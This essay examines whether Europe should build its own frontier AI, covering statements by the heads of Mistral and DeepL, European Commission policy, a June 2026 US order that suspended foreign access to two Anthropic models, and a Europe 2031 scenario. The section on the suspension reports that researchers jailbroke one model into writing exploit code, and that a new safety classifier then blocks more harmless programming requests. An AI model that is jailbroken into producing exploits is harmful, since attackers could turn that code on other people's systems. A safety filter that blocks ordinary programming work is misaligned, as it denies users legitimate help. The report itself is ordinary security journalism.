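# Should Europe build frontier AI? The case made by the heads of Mistral and DeepL in October 2026

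## What the two chief executives said, and the background to it

In October 2026 the heads of two European AI companies publicly argued that Europe must keep building its own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, published an essay on 15 October that called leaving such models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake", and he repeated the argument on a talk show five days later. Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, made the same argument in an interview with Politico, as Constantin reported in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (2026). They were answering Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, who had told the European Parliament in September that Europe could gain the most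 from frontier technology without developing it. They were also answering people in their own industry. According to *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026), Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal-software company Legora, considers it unrealistic for Europe to have a competitive frontier lab (an organisation that trains frontier models or tries to) and sees its chance in products built on models it buys from others.

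### How a frontier model is made and sold

The models in dispute take in text, images or sound and produce an answer piece by piece, in units called tokens. Mensch told French lawmakers at a hearing in May 2026 that a token is a few letters of a word, a digit, a few pixels or a very short sound, and that the model handles each one as a number between 0 and 65,000 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). What the model does with those numbers depends on its parameters, a huge collection of other numbers that nobody writes by hand.

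Training produces the parameters. In the usual method, software repeatedly feeds the model vast amounts of data, checks how well it predicts the next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. This takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing power of specialised processors, mostly graphics chips (GPUs). The chips have to be close together because they constantly exchange results. Mensch said Mistral needs tens of megawatts of electricity for training alone.

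A newly trained model is good at continuing text and not much else, so developers tune it. In the first years of generative AI, they had people rank the model's answers, which was enough to produce models that could hold a conversation. Mensch said this changed in 2023 and 2024. Mistral now mostly uses what he called environments, in which the model edits some code, a program runs it, and developers use the result to train the model. The people who still label data for Mistral have doctorates and work on problems such as particle physics or security flaws in code. Developers also use large models to produce smaller, cheaper ones, which is called distillation. Mistral does this on a large scale, but when a lawmaker asked whether it was a way to catch up with the leaders, Mensch said that it cuts costs and does not make up lost time.

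Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A company pays the large cost of training before it can sell anything, while the cost of inference grows with each customer. Inference can also run in several 100-megawatt data centres instead of one giant site. Mensch said one Mistral model costs customers €1 per million tokens they send and €3 per million tokens it generates.

He also gave a rule of thumb that a data centre drawing one gigawatt costs about $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and can bring in about $20 billion a year. The remaining $10 billion a year pays for research, above all for training the next model. If that is roughly right, a company with few customers for inference has little money for training, and its next model is likely to be worse as a result. He was raising money to build such centres when he gave these figures, and he conceded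 in the same hearing that the industry had not fully reached this balance.

The developer of a trained model decides who may hold its parameters, or weights. The owner of a closed model keeps them, and customers send requests to the owner's service on the owner's terms. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download under a licence it chooses, and anyone with suitable machines can then run and modify the model. A downloaded copy keeps working whatever its maker does later, but it does not give its holder the data, staff or compute to train a successor, and models quickly fall behind newer ones.

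Mistral offers a commercial arrangement in between. It installs its software on the client's own machines, the client pays for the hardware, and Mistral charges a licence fee and sells additional services. Mistral also offers the more usual arrangement, in which it hosts the model and bills by the token.

People in the industry distinguish between the model layer, which is the general models, and the application layer, which is the products that companies build on them for particular uses. Legora works at the application layer. It sells software to lawyers and does not try to train a frontier model. Junestrand in effect argues that Europe should do the same across the economy. Mensch wants Europe to work at both layers, as his own company already does.

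### Mistral and DeepL

Mensch founded Mistral on 28 April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. All three had worked for large American technology companies, and Mensch told the lawmakers that the experience had convinced them an oligopoly was forming. They began with about fifteen people in France and England, nearly all researchers, and gave their first model away. Mensch said they did this because an open model is a way for a newcomer to dislodge established firms.

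By May 2026 the company had 1,000 employees and a valuation of €12 billion, was spending €1 billion a year on research and development, and hoped to reach €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. Its customers are mostly large companies and public bodies, including the bank BNP Paribas, the carmaker Stellantis and the French state employment agency. About three quarters of its revenue comes from Europe, and about a fifth of its software sales are to public buyers. Venture capital firms own just under 30% of it. Mensch said he would gladly have taken European ones, but there were none. In a policy paper of April 2026, Mistral AI describes itself as "a frontier AI company in Europe". It is trying to build frontier AI, and the two camps disagree in large part about whether it has the means to keep doing so.

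DeepL, a narrower business based in Cologne, opened its online translator in 2017 and sells translation and other language tools, chiefly to companies. It trains its own models. It has a direct stake in the question because it already competes with the American frontier labs, which sell general-purpose models that translate well and handle many other tasks. If DeepL stopped training models and rented one from these labs, it would be paying its competitors for the technology its products depend on most.

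Kutylowski's position still differs slightly from Mensch's. DeepL has lived for years on specialised translation models, which are not frontier models. This is some evidence that a European company can make a living between the frontier and the pure application layer. When Kutylowski says "We need our own models, and we need the whole value chain", as Constantin quotes him, he is asking Europe to do more than DeepL does. Mensch and Kutylowski would both gain if European governments and firms took their advice. Junestrand would also gain if they took his, since Legora depends on cheap access to other companies' models.

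### What the Commission wanted in 2025

Until recently, the Commission had been on Mensch's side. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen said that "the AI race is far from over" and that leadership was "still up for grabs", Fortune (2025) reported. She announced InvestAI, a plan to bring together €200 billion for AI in Europe, with €50 billion from the EU and the rest from companies and investors. Of the total, €20 billion was for AI gigafactories, the EU's name for very large, publicly supported AI computing centres.

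In *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the European Commission described these centres as four sites with around 100,000 chips each, specialised in training the largest and most complex models and open to small companies as well as big ones. Von der Leyen compared the scheme to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states run together. Two months later the plan had grown to as many as five sites. In its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), the Commission put the EU's best public AI supercomputers at up to 25,000 advanced processors and argued that the next wave of models would need far more. It called for leadership "both in developing and using AI", so at that point it saw no need to choose between the two.

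In September 2025, von der Leyen (2025) told the Parliament that "A European AI is essential for our future independence", a sentence that people now hold against her. She was giving her State of the Union address, the yearly speech in which the Commission president sets out priorities. She promised massive investment in gigafactories, which would help start-ups "develop, train, and deploy their next-generation AI models". The passage is vaguer than its reputation, since it does not mention frontier models or define "a European AI". But the Commission had published a strategy paper the day before, and according to heise online's *Resilience 2.0*, it wanted to support the most advanced European base models to avoid depending on the United States and China. Brussels calls this idea technological sovereignty, meaning the ability of a state or region to keep using, checking and changing the technology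 it relies on, whatever others decide.

The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building gigafactories, at 60 sites in 16 member states, Tech Policy Press reported, though these did not commit anyone to build. In October 2025 the Commission added a Frontier AI Initiative, which Inside Privacy describes as a plan to bring industry and universities together from early 2026 to speed up work on highly capable general models. The Decoder reported that it would include Europe-wide competitions for open frontier models. In May 2026 von der Leyen was still saying that Europe had the "right conditions" to become a world leader in AI. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI*, found this claim much less credible than the account Mensch had just given in Paris. Her speech of September 2026 was a change of course, which Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for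 Europe's Tech Ambitions*, call "a major shift".

### Mensch's two-year deadline, May 2026

Mensch had set out most of his argument five months before the essay. On 12 May 2026 he testified under oath to a French National Assembly committee investigating France's digital dependencies. Philippe Latombe, the committee's president, asked him which stage Europe must not miss and by when it had to invest. Mensch answered that Europe had to start investing hundreds of billions of dollars immediately, and that "in two years, it will be too late".

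His main reason was electricity. France produces about nine gigawatts more than it uses, on average, and the surplus attracts data centre builders. Mensch expected the companies with the most capital, which are American, to take that surplus within two years. After that, anyone who wanted to run AI in France would have to wait for new power stations. He said European law obliges the grid to treat customers neutrally, so the state cannot just reserve power for European firms, and sites go to whoever can pay.

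The physical part of this is plausible. A local deputy said at the hearing that one campus, at Fouju south-east of Paris, will draw 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts, and six of that size would use up the surplus. It is less likely that anyone could build six in two years. Mistral does not expect to reach one gigawatt before 2028 or 2029, and Mensch called even that insufficient. The deadline makes much more sense as a date for reserving land and power than as a date by which the contest is over.

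The second reason was demand. Mensch said that Europe imports 80% of its digital services from the largest cloud companies and that the American share is still growing. European firms have not yet grasped how much AI they will use, so they do not sign the long contracts that would let Mistral borrow and build. American companies can afford to build first and find customers later. He proposed directing public purchasing to European AI suppliers, and put public demand at nearly 50% of Europe's GDP. That figure far overstates what governments could redirect, because it is close to all public spending, including pensions and salaries. The European Commission puts public procurement at a little over 15% of GDP.

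Mensch also raised the trade balance. Mistral's use of AI costs the equivalent of 10% of its wage bill, and he expected all of Europe to reach that share within three or four years, which he put at about €1 trillion a year. If Europe imported the technology, the whole sum would add to the trade deficit and pay for research elsewhere. Supplying only the electricity would not help much, because it accounts for about a tenth of the cost of a token.

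There are reasons to doubt these numbers. Later in the same hearing, Mensch valued the same 10% at €8 trillion a year, based on €10,000 for each of 400 million people, but that multiplication gives €4 trillion. And 400 million is close to the EU's whole population, including children and pensioners, so it can't be the size of the workforce. The first figure is easier to defend, but it still assumes that bakeries and bus companies will soon spend on AI as a software company does. The general argument still holds, because Europe imports most of these services and AI spending is rising, but the figures given at the hearing are not a reliable guide to the amounts involved.

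The Commission's programme was also small by Mensch's standards. He assumed two kilowatts per chip, so five gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would draw about one gigawatt. By his figures, that would cost around $50 billion over five years. The Commission had hoped to raise €20 billion for them.

The points about power and demand support building European data centres, but those could run somebody else's open-weight model. Mensch gave two reasons for also training models in Europe. The first was that hosting and storage earn very little, so a newcomer has to start with AI, where the profit is, and then expand down into the rest of the cloud business. French Tech Journal quotes him as saying "You have to start from high-value services". The second was that Mistral sees training large models, despite the great expense, as the only way to know what is in a model and control how it behaves.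 He added that the language and code models produce reflect the habits and biases of whoever makes them.

Asked in effect whether Europe could compete without foreign suppliers, Mistral's chief executive told the Assemblée nationale committee that the answer was "obviously no". Mistral itself buys foreign chips and takes foreign capital. He wanted Europe to have the kind of leverage that a region has in trade negotiations when it exports something rather than importing everything. Without it, he said at the end, "we will become a vassal state".

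Mensch's last reason was security of supply. Armies already use AI to sift intelligence and help with decisions on the battlefield, and a seller may refuse to supply a country that has to import it. He said that anyone who builds AI into essential civilian services also has to be sure that nobody can cut off access, and he told the committee that this was not a theoretical question.

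## June 2026: foreign users lose access to Anthropic's strongest models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American frontier lab Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. A month earlier, Mensch had told French lawmakers that a cut-off was not a theoretical question. The episode has come up in nearly every European argument about AI since, including Mensch's October essay. Press accounts disagree on several details, including how long the suspension lasted and which European bodies it affected.

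### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Both were built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use AI to find and fix security flaws in software. Both models were closed, so customers had no copy they could keep using if they lost access.

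The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It arrived that Friday at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

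The government required a licence for foreign users with immediate effect. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, though the government had not ordered a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic's other models kept running, including Opus 4.8, the next strongest.

Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department notify a single company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China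 and Russia. An export control expert said the department had never used the first power before, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Both grounds are shaky. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, allies included. Customers of a closed model also never receive the model itself, and in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department took the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

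No court ruled on the matter. Legion LegalTech, a Californian start-up with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. The government could send another such letter, and the question would still be open.

The two sides gave different reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he did not explain what they could do with them. Anthropic said officials had told it about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traced this to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that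 every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

The administration's account was that Amazon raised a concern and Anthropic failed to take it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026).

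These accounts are compatible, since the jailbreak could have prompted the order and the risk of diversion could have been its legal basis. There may also have been a political motive. Anthropic had refused earlier in the year to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Birchall (2026), in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*, suggests that the order may have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreign users, which is plausible, though nobody has shown it.

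### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale worldwide on 1 July.

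The controls therefore lasted 18 days, the figure given in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Ordinary customers got Fable 5 back a day later. The two weeks in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) is too short, unless the count stops when the first American organisations regained Mythos 5. S&P Global's "roughly 2.5 weeks" is about right, as is the "about three weeks" in Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), if rounded up.

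A more important disagreement is over how complete the return was. Lutnick's letter of 30 June lifted the export licence requirement in full, but in practice the US government still had a say in whether Anthropic's foreign partners got Mythos 5. On that day Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over when its international Glasswing partners could have the model again. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that it initially stayed with approved US organisations.

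Anthropic also made concessions. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and compute for joint research.

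Other labs were under similar pressure. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". European companies that depend on either lab could face such restrictions again.

### Effects in Europe

There is little evidence that the suspension did much damage in Europe. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so hardly anyone could have built an important process around it. The research firm Gartner advised companies to move affected work to Opus-class models or to models from OpenAI or Google, and to pause any work for which a change of model was unacceptable. This was inconvenient for technology departments, but most of the work could continue.

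Anthropic reportedly had more than 300,000 business customers, and said its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. The executives Birchall spoke to were shocked and worried about the future but did not report losses. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that the United States could cut off access. Arno Schäfer of the Finnish cloud company UpCloud said decision-makers now saw sovereignty as a question of business continuity. He has a commercial interest in that view because he sells an alternative to American clouds.

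Fortune (2026) reported that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. His statement doesn't establish whether any patient or research project suffered. Legion, the American company that sued, made the most specific claim of harm. According to TechSpot, it said every day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, though it had an obvious reason to overstate the damage.

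ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, almost certainly did not lose access, although The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists it among the organisations that did. Anthropic had only offered the agency access to its Mythos model at the end of May, and an ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency did not yet have it, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 around September, but did not have access to the newer version 5.1.

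The American order explains only part of the delay in ENISA's access. The EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, and the two sides spent months negotiating over what ENISA could do with it. The delay matters more than the lost weeks of Fable 5, because a model that finds security flaws is most useful to defenders before attackers have something similar, and ENISA got it late and one version behind.

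Being a US ally evidently did not get any country better terms. The Next Web reports that the British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The Commission held its own talks in Washington. According to Euronews (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the Commission was looking at the practical consequences for European users.

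European experts agreed that losing access was a warning but disagreed on how to respond. *Dependence Day?* (2026), which the French AI and Digital Council published three days after the order, treats it as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. French politicians called for faster support for Mistral. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, some researchers wanted huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

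### A scenario published the day before

By coincidence, a detailed version of the second view had appeared on 11 June. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) tells the story of a Europe that loses control of its future because it depends on other countries' AI. Daan Juijn works at Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank. His co-authors include Judith Dada, a venture capitalist who advises the German government, and Michiel Bakker, an MIT professor and Google DeepMind researcher. In Europe 2031's *About* (2026), they write that they took no money from the AI industry and contributed in a personal capacity. They add that the story is "not meant to be a prediction", though they want readers to take this kind of future very seriously.

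The summary of Europe 2031 begins with real events. In early 2025, Europeans took the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as proof that compute barely matters. The EU then announced €200 billion for AI, which the paper describes as mostly repackaged money and hoped-for private investment. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed, European sceptics decided that AI was a bubble. By mid-2026, Europe controlled 5% of the world's AI compute, compared with 80% for the United States.

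The invented part begins in 2027, when criminals use a freely available model as capable as Mythos for a wave of ransomware attacks. The organisations locked out of their systems are those that had switched to weaker European AI suppliers. The United States and China respond by banning open frontier models, which leaves Europe with closed American ones. In 2028 the United States forces the Netherlands to stop ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers depend on, from selling its older equipment to China, and Europe gets nothing in return.

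In 2029 compute becomes so scarce that the United States rations it by country. Most of Europe is put in the second tier and loses half of its allocation from American cloud companies. EU governments consider trade retaliation but can't find a large enough majority. Europe's growth falls behind America's, and public debt rises. A leading American AI company buys up struggling European carmakers to build robots in their factories. In 2031 the White House demands control of ASML, and Europe has to choose between American protection, dependence on China and isolation.

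The scenario depends heavily on the ban on open models in 2027. Without it, European companies could fall back on open-weight models, and rationing would hurt much less. A serious attack may lead to a ban, as in the scenario, but two rival governments would have to impose one at roughly the same time.

Several commentators saw the events of June as the scenario coming true early. *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026) and *Where is European AI compute heading?* (AI World, 2026) both point out that the scenario had placed such restrictions in 2029. The scenario was right that Washington can decide which foreigners use American models, but the details differ. In the scenario, the United States rations a scarce resource and favours certain allies for the long term. In June it acted on a security concern, treated Britain and China alike, and reversed itself within three weeks.

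### Would American data centres in Europe help?

The paper says it is unlikely that Europe can still compete in large language models, so it does not propose a European frontier lab. It makes five recommendations: massive investment in compute and its supply chains, a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan, labour market reform, support for robotics and industrial AI, and a positive vision of what AI could do for society.

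The first is the most contested. They want tens of gigawatts of data centres on European soil, with special economic zones and much faster permits. They think Europe cannot build so much by itself, so they want it to work with American providers, provided the infrastructure stays under European jurisdiction and Europe gets guaranteed access to frontier models. Kaltheuner's *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast* specifies that this compute is for inference, not training.

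Running a large part of the world's AI in European data centres is meant to give the United States something to lose if it cuts Europe off. The research organisation RAND made a similar proposal to the Commission under the name "strategic indispensability". Mensch also wants the data centres, but with European owners and for training as well as inference.

Critics object that the plan would deepen the dependence it is meant to end. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports that European researchers at a conference in Leuven on 24 June dismissed American-owned data centres as contrary to Europe's sovereignty interests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, worried separately that copying the American model of huge autonomous systems would be unsafe.

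The legal side of the objection is strong. An American company has to obey US sanctions and export controls wherever its machines are, and only the US government can agree to limit these powers, as Lawfare explains. A contract guaranteeing European customers access to Fable 5 would not have preserved their access in June, because Anthropic wanted to serve them but was not allowed to. The EU's cloud rules reflect a related concern about data. According to Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*, US-controlled providers cannot meet the two highest assurance levels as they are now organised, because American authorities can compel them to hand over data.

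The closest thing to a reply is in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which argues that if a continent had 50% of the world's compute, any company or country would "definitely think twice" about restricting its access. This argument about incentives is reasonable as far as it goes, but the same forecast expects Europe to host only 3–5% of global AI compute by the end of the decade, compared with about 70% in the United States. Europe would need at least ten times its expected share to reach 50%, and the passage gives no smaller share that would be enough.

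It is also unclear whether the officials who wrote the June letter were weighing consequences in this way. They acted three days after the release, without a review by other departments, and Americans lost the models too as a result. More compute in Europe might have got the order reversed faster, but I would not count on it to prevent such an order.

If an American provider had to withdraw its model, European jurisdiction would still give governments some control over the buildings and chips. Governments would then need another model to run on those chips. This could be a European frontier model, or an older or weaker open-weight model, from any country, that somebody had downloaded in advance.

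The suspension therefore supports only part of Mensch's case. Europeans lost access because of a dispute between the US government and an American company, over a risk that had nothing to do with Europe, and they had no way to appeal. The US government's letter would not have applied to a frontier lab in Europe. But Mistral's models trailed the American ones, and the company depends on foreign chips, which are a much more common target for export controls than access to a chatbot. In June, most customers could manage with Opus 4.8 or a rival American model for 18 days. A longer order covering every American lab would be much harder to manage, and the value of a European lab would then depend on how much better its models were than the open-weight ones already on European machines.

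## September 2026: the case for using frontier AI instead of building it

After the June suspension, the Commission argued for using frontier AI rather than promising a European rival to Anthropic. In her State of the Union address on 16 September, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europeans need not develop frontier technology themselves to be "the ones who draw the greatest value from it", as Soares and Jahangir quote her. One of her advisers had given the commissioners much the same advice on 4 September, and Max Junestrand of Legora made the point more bluntly on 22 September.

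The case for using frontier AI instead of building it is stronger than its critics tend to admit. Most of the benefit of a general technology goes to the people and firms who use it well, wherever it was developed. If Europe spends its money trying to catch up with the American labs, it may end up with a model that few Europeans would choose to use.

### What von der Leyen said and did not say

Von der Leyen tied her claim to industries in which Europe already has strong companies and plenty of data. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the speech, lists health, transport, agri-food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, with initiatives to follow in November. Martin Hullin of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, wrote in BSt Europe's *State of the European Union 2026* (2026) that Europe had finally identified its unique selling point.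 Von der Leyen repeated the argument at a summit in Dublin on 13 November, according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026).

The idea is that the labs trained their general models largely on text and images from the internet, which anyone can collect, but European manufacturers and hospitals own the records of how a turbine wears out or how patients with a rare disease respond to a drug. A company with access to those records can combine them with a bought model and sell something that OpenAI cannot easily copy.

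A drawback of using a closed model on patient records is that the hospital has to send them to the model's owner or to a cloud company that hosts it. Contracts can forbid the owner to train on the data, but the hospital has to trust that the owner complies. With an open-weight model, the hospital could keep all the data on site.

Von der Leyen did not announce an end to European model-building, though many people understood her that way. The Chinese news site 观察者网 ran a headline saying she wanted to give up chasing China and the United States (*冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了*, 2026). The same article describes two European projects still going ahead. In late July the Commission had started a €30 billion plan for seven AI computing centres, and a group of companies led by the Italian firm Domyn was training a frontier model to handle all the EU's official languages.

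In the speech itself, she counted the gigafactories among her achievements. She also listed a technological sovereignty package, which includes new laws on chips and cloud computing. Margarida Silva, a researcher at the Dutch research centre SOMO, told Soares and Jahangir that the cloud law aims to triple the EU's compute. A longer European Commission brochure with the same title as the summary still includes AI among the industries Europe can lead. So she lowered the aim for frontier models without cancelling anything. She also called for the labs to slow down, a separate argument that has its own consequences for Mistral.

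Von der Leyen was content for Europe to import frontier AI, but she was much more worried about other imports. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), she told the Parliament that Europe depends on China for more than 80% of many critical raw materials, and she promised a new European body to buy and stockpile them. She also said imported fossil fuels had cost an extra €90 billion since the start of the Middle East conflict, and proposed home-grown energy as the answer. She expects factories and hospitals to rely on frontier AI, but a government can't stockpile a closed model as it can lithium. Hullin noticed that she avoided naming the United States and left it unclear who would own the planned data centres.

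### Snabe's advice to put productivity first

The adviser was Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish executive who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens. His title is Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence (European Commission, *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*). He took the post in June 2026 to advise von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and to write a report on industrial AI. His brief also covers data centres and chips.

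On 4 September Snabe told the 27 commissioners at a private seminar that using AI to lift Europe's slow productivity mattered more than racing to build the best models (Stanciuc, *EU’s AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI*, 2026). The account comes from two Commission officials who spoke to Politico, so his exact words are not public. A week earlier, a Commission expert had made a similar case to the commissioners' chiefs of staff. In slides, the expert suggested simpler rules for trials of driverless cars, a digital adviser for farmers, and protected pools of health data to help doctors tailor treatment to each patient.

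Snabe puts productivity, or output per hour worked, first, and a rough comparison shows why. The EU's economy produces about €18 trillion a year. If modest gains across hospitals, factories and offices raised that by 1%, Europeans would gain about €180 billion a year, whoever had trained the AI models. Even if Mistral's sales grew to €20 billion, twenty times what it hopes for, they would equal only about a ninth of that gain. The bill for imported models would reduce the gain, but it would have to reach €180 billion a year to cancel it.

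The comparison assumes that Europeans can buy good models at a bearable price for as long as they need them. Snabe himself seems to doubt this. According to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), the blueprint he delivered on 30 November called Europe far behind in developing AI and well placed to gain from using it, but also recommended that Europe develop its own language and industrial models. He also wanted Europe to have 15% of the world's AI compute by 2030. Margrethe Vestager, a former commissioner, and the economist Philippe Aghion had called for the same share in September, when Stanciuc presented it as an alternative to his approach.

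Snabe is not neutral, because Siemens sells industrial software and would benefit from a policy that favours industrial AI. He also sat on boards at Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's frontier models, and at the American software company C3.ai. He agreed to suspend both roles until his term ends in March 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). These ties don't make the productivity argument wrong, and many economists without such ties would agree with it.

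### Junestrand's position

Junestrand told Politico at a conference in Amsterdam on 22 September that Europe should put no effort into a frontier lab of its own. He called the idea wishful thinking, as Stanciuc reported in *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking* (2026). He sees models as an input and thinks the value is in what companies build with them, where Europe has a chance to lead the world. A month later he was still urging governments and companies to use their resources to create value with the technology instead of trying to catch up.

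Junestrand's best evidence is his own company, Legora. His letter in Fortune, *We just raised another $550 million* (2026), describes the choice Legora faced when it started in 2023. Many people said that a legal AI company had to fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on legal examples. Legora lacked the money, and fine-tuning did not seem to work at its scale. Most of what lawyers needed was outside the model anyway: security, privacy, and software that could read awkward documents and work through large collections of them.

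So Legora bought models and built the rest. It now employs more than 150 former lawyers who work inside customers' teams. When a large American law firm wanted to switch to Legora but needed a feature the product lacked, one of these lawyers flew from New York to Stockholm and worked with the engineers for a week and a half until they had added it. After three years, Legora has more than 2,400 customers and over $200 million in annual recurring revenue. This is good evidence that a European company can grow fast using other companies' models, and can sell to Americans.

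At an event in Turin on 8 October, Junestrand said that sovereignty in business software and consumer apps was an excuse for companies "not bold enough to compete globally", according to Constantin's *Legora’s Max Junestrand says sovereignty belongs in energy, not apps* (2026). A firm with offices in Europe, the United States and Asia wants one product for all of them, so a specifically European one makes no sense for it. He accepted that sovereignty matters for energy, defence and infrastructure.

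This is persuasive about legal software, but it leaves open whether a frontier model is more like an app or a power station. Someone who expects thousands of products to run on a handful of models soon would call those models infrastructure, and Junestrand's own exception would then cover them. His investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, of the American firm General Catalyst, argued at the same event that Europe must own its energy and compute, the layers beneath the models. Services make up 70% of Europe's GDP, she said, and AI is beginning to replace some of that work, so without its own compute Europe would see wealth leave for the United States or elsewhere.

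Junestrand was also raising money. Bloomberg reported on the day of his Amsterdam interview that Legora was in talks to raise at least $300 million at a valuation of about $8.5 billion, and a month later it had raised $550 million at $8.8 billion. According to Stanciuc, Legora runs entirely on models it buys from American labs, though Junestrand's letter mentions some extra training for narrow jobs. A European lab would be one more supplier for Legora, so Junestrand has no reason to fear one. But he would lose if governments moved money from applications to models, or told public buyers to prefer products that run on European models.

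In the Amsterdam interview, Politico also asked Junestrand about delays. Over the past year, European customers had repeatedly waited longer than Americans for the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because American firms and security agencies got them first. Junestrand agreed that this was absolutely a competitive disadvantage. Neither he nor Politico said how long the delays were. The concession is awkward because he is asking the rest of Europe to rely on the same suppliers.

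### Who keeps the profit

Both camps discuss who will profit from AI, which depends on how easily buyers can replace one model with another. If models are commoditised, meaning that rival models become interchangeable and compete on price, the labs earn thin margins and the profit moves to applications and their users. If the best models stay scarce and well ahead of the rest, their owners can charge more for them.

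Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a law firm would pay up to €100 for an AI contract review that uses the best model, but only €60 for one that uses the next-best model, which misses more. Running either model costs its owner €5 per review, and the legal-software company has other costs of €30 per review.

If several labs have equally good models, they undercut each other until the price is close to €5. That leaves €65 for the software company and the law firm to divide. If only one lab has the best model, and the next-best still sells for €5, that lab can charge up to €45 before the software company would do better with the weaker model. At €45, the lab makes €40 on every review, and €25 is left for everyone else.

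| Situation | Most the leading lab can charge | Lab's margin before training costs | Left for the software company and its customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several labs are equally good | about €5 | about €0 | €65 |
| One lab leads, and the next-best review is worth €60 | €45 | €40 | €25 |
| One lab leads, and the next-best review is worth €80 | €25 | €20 | €45 |

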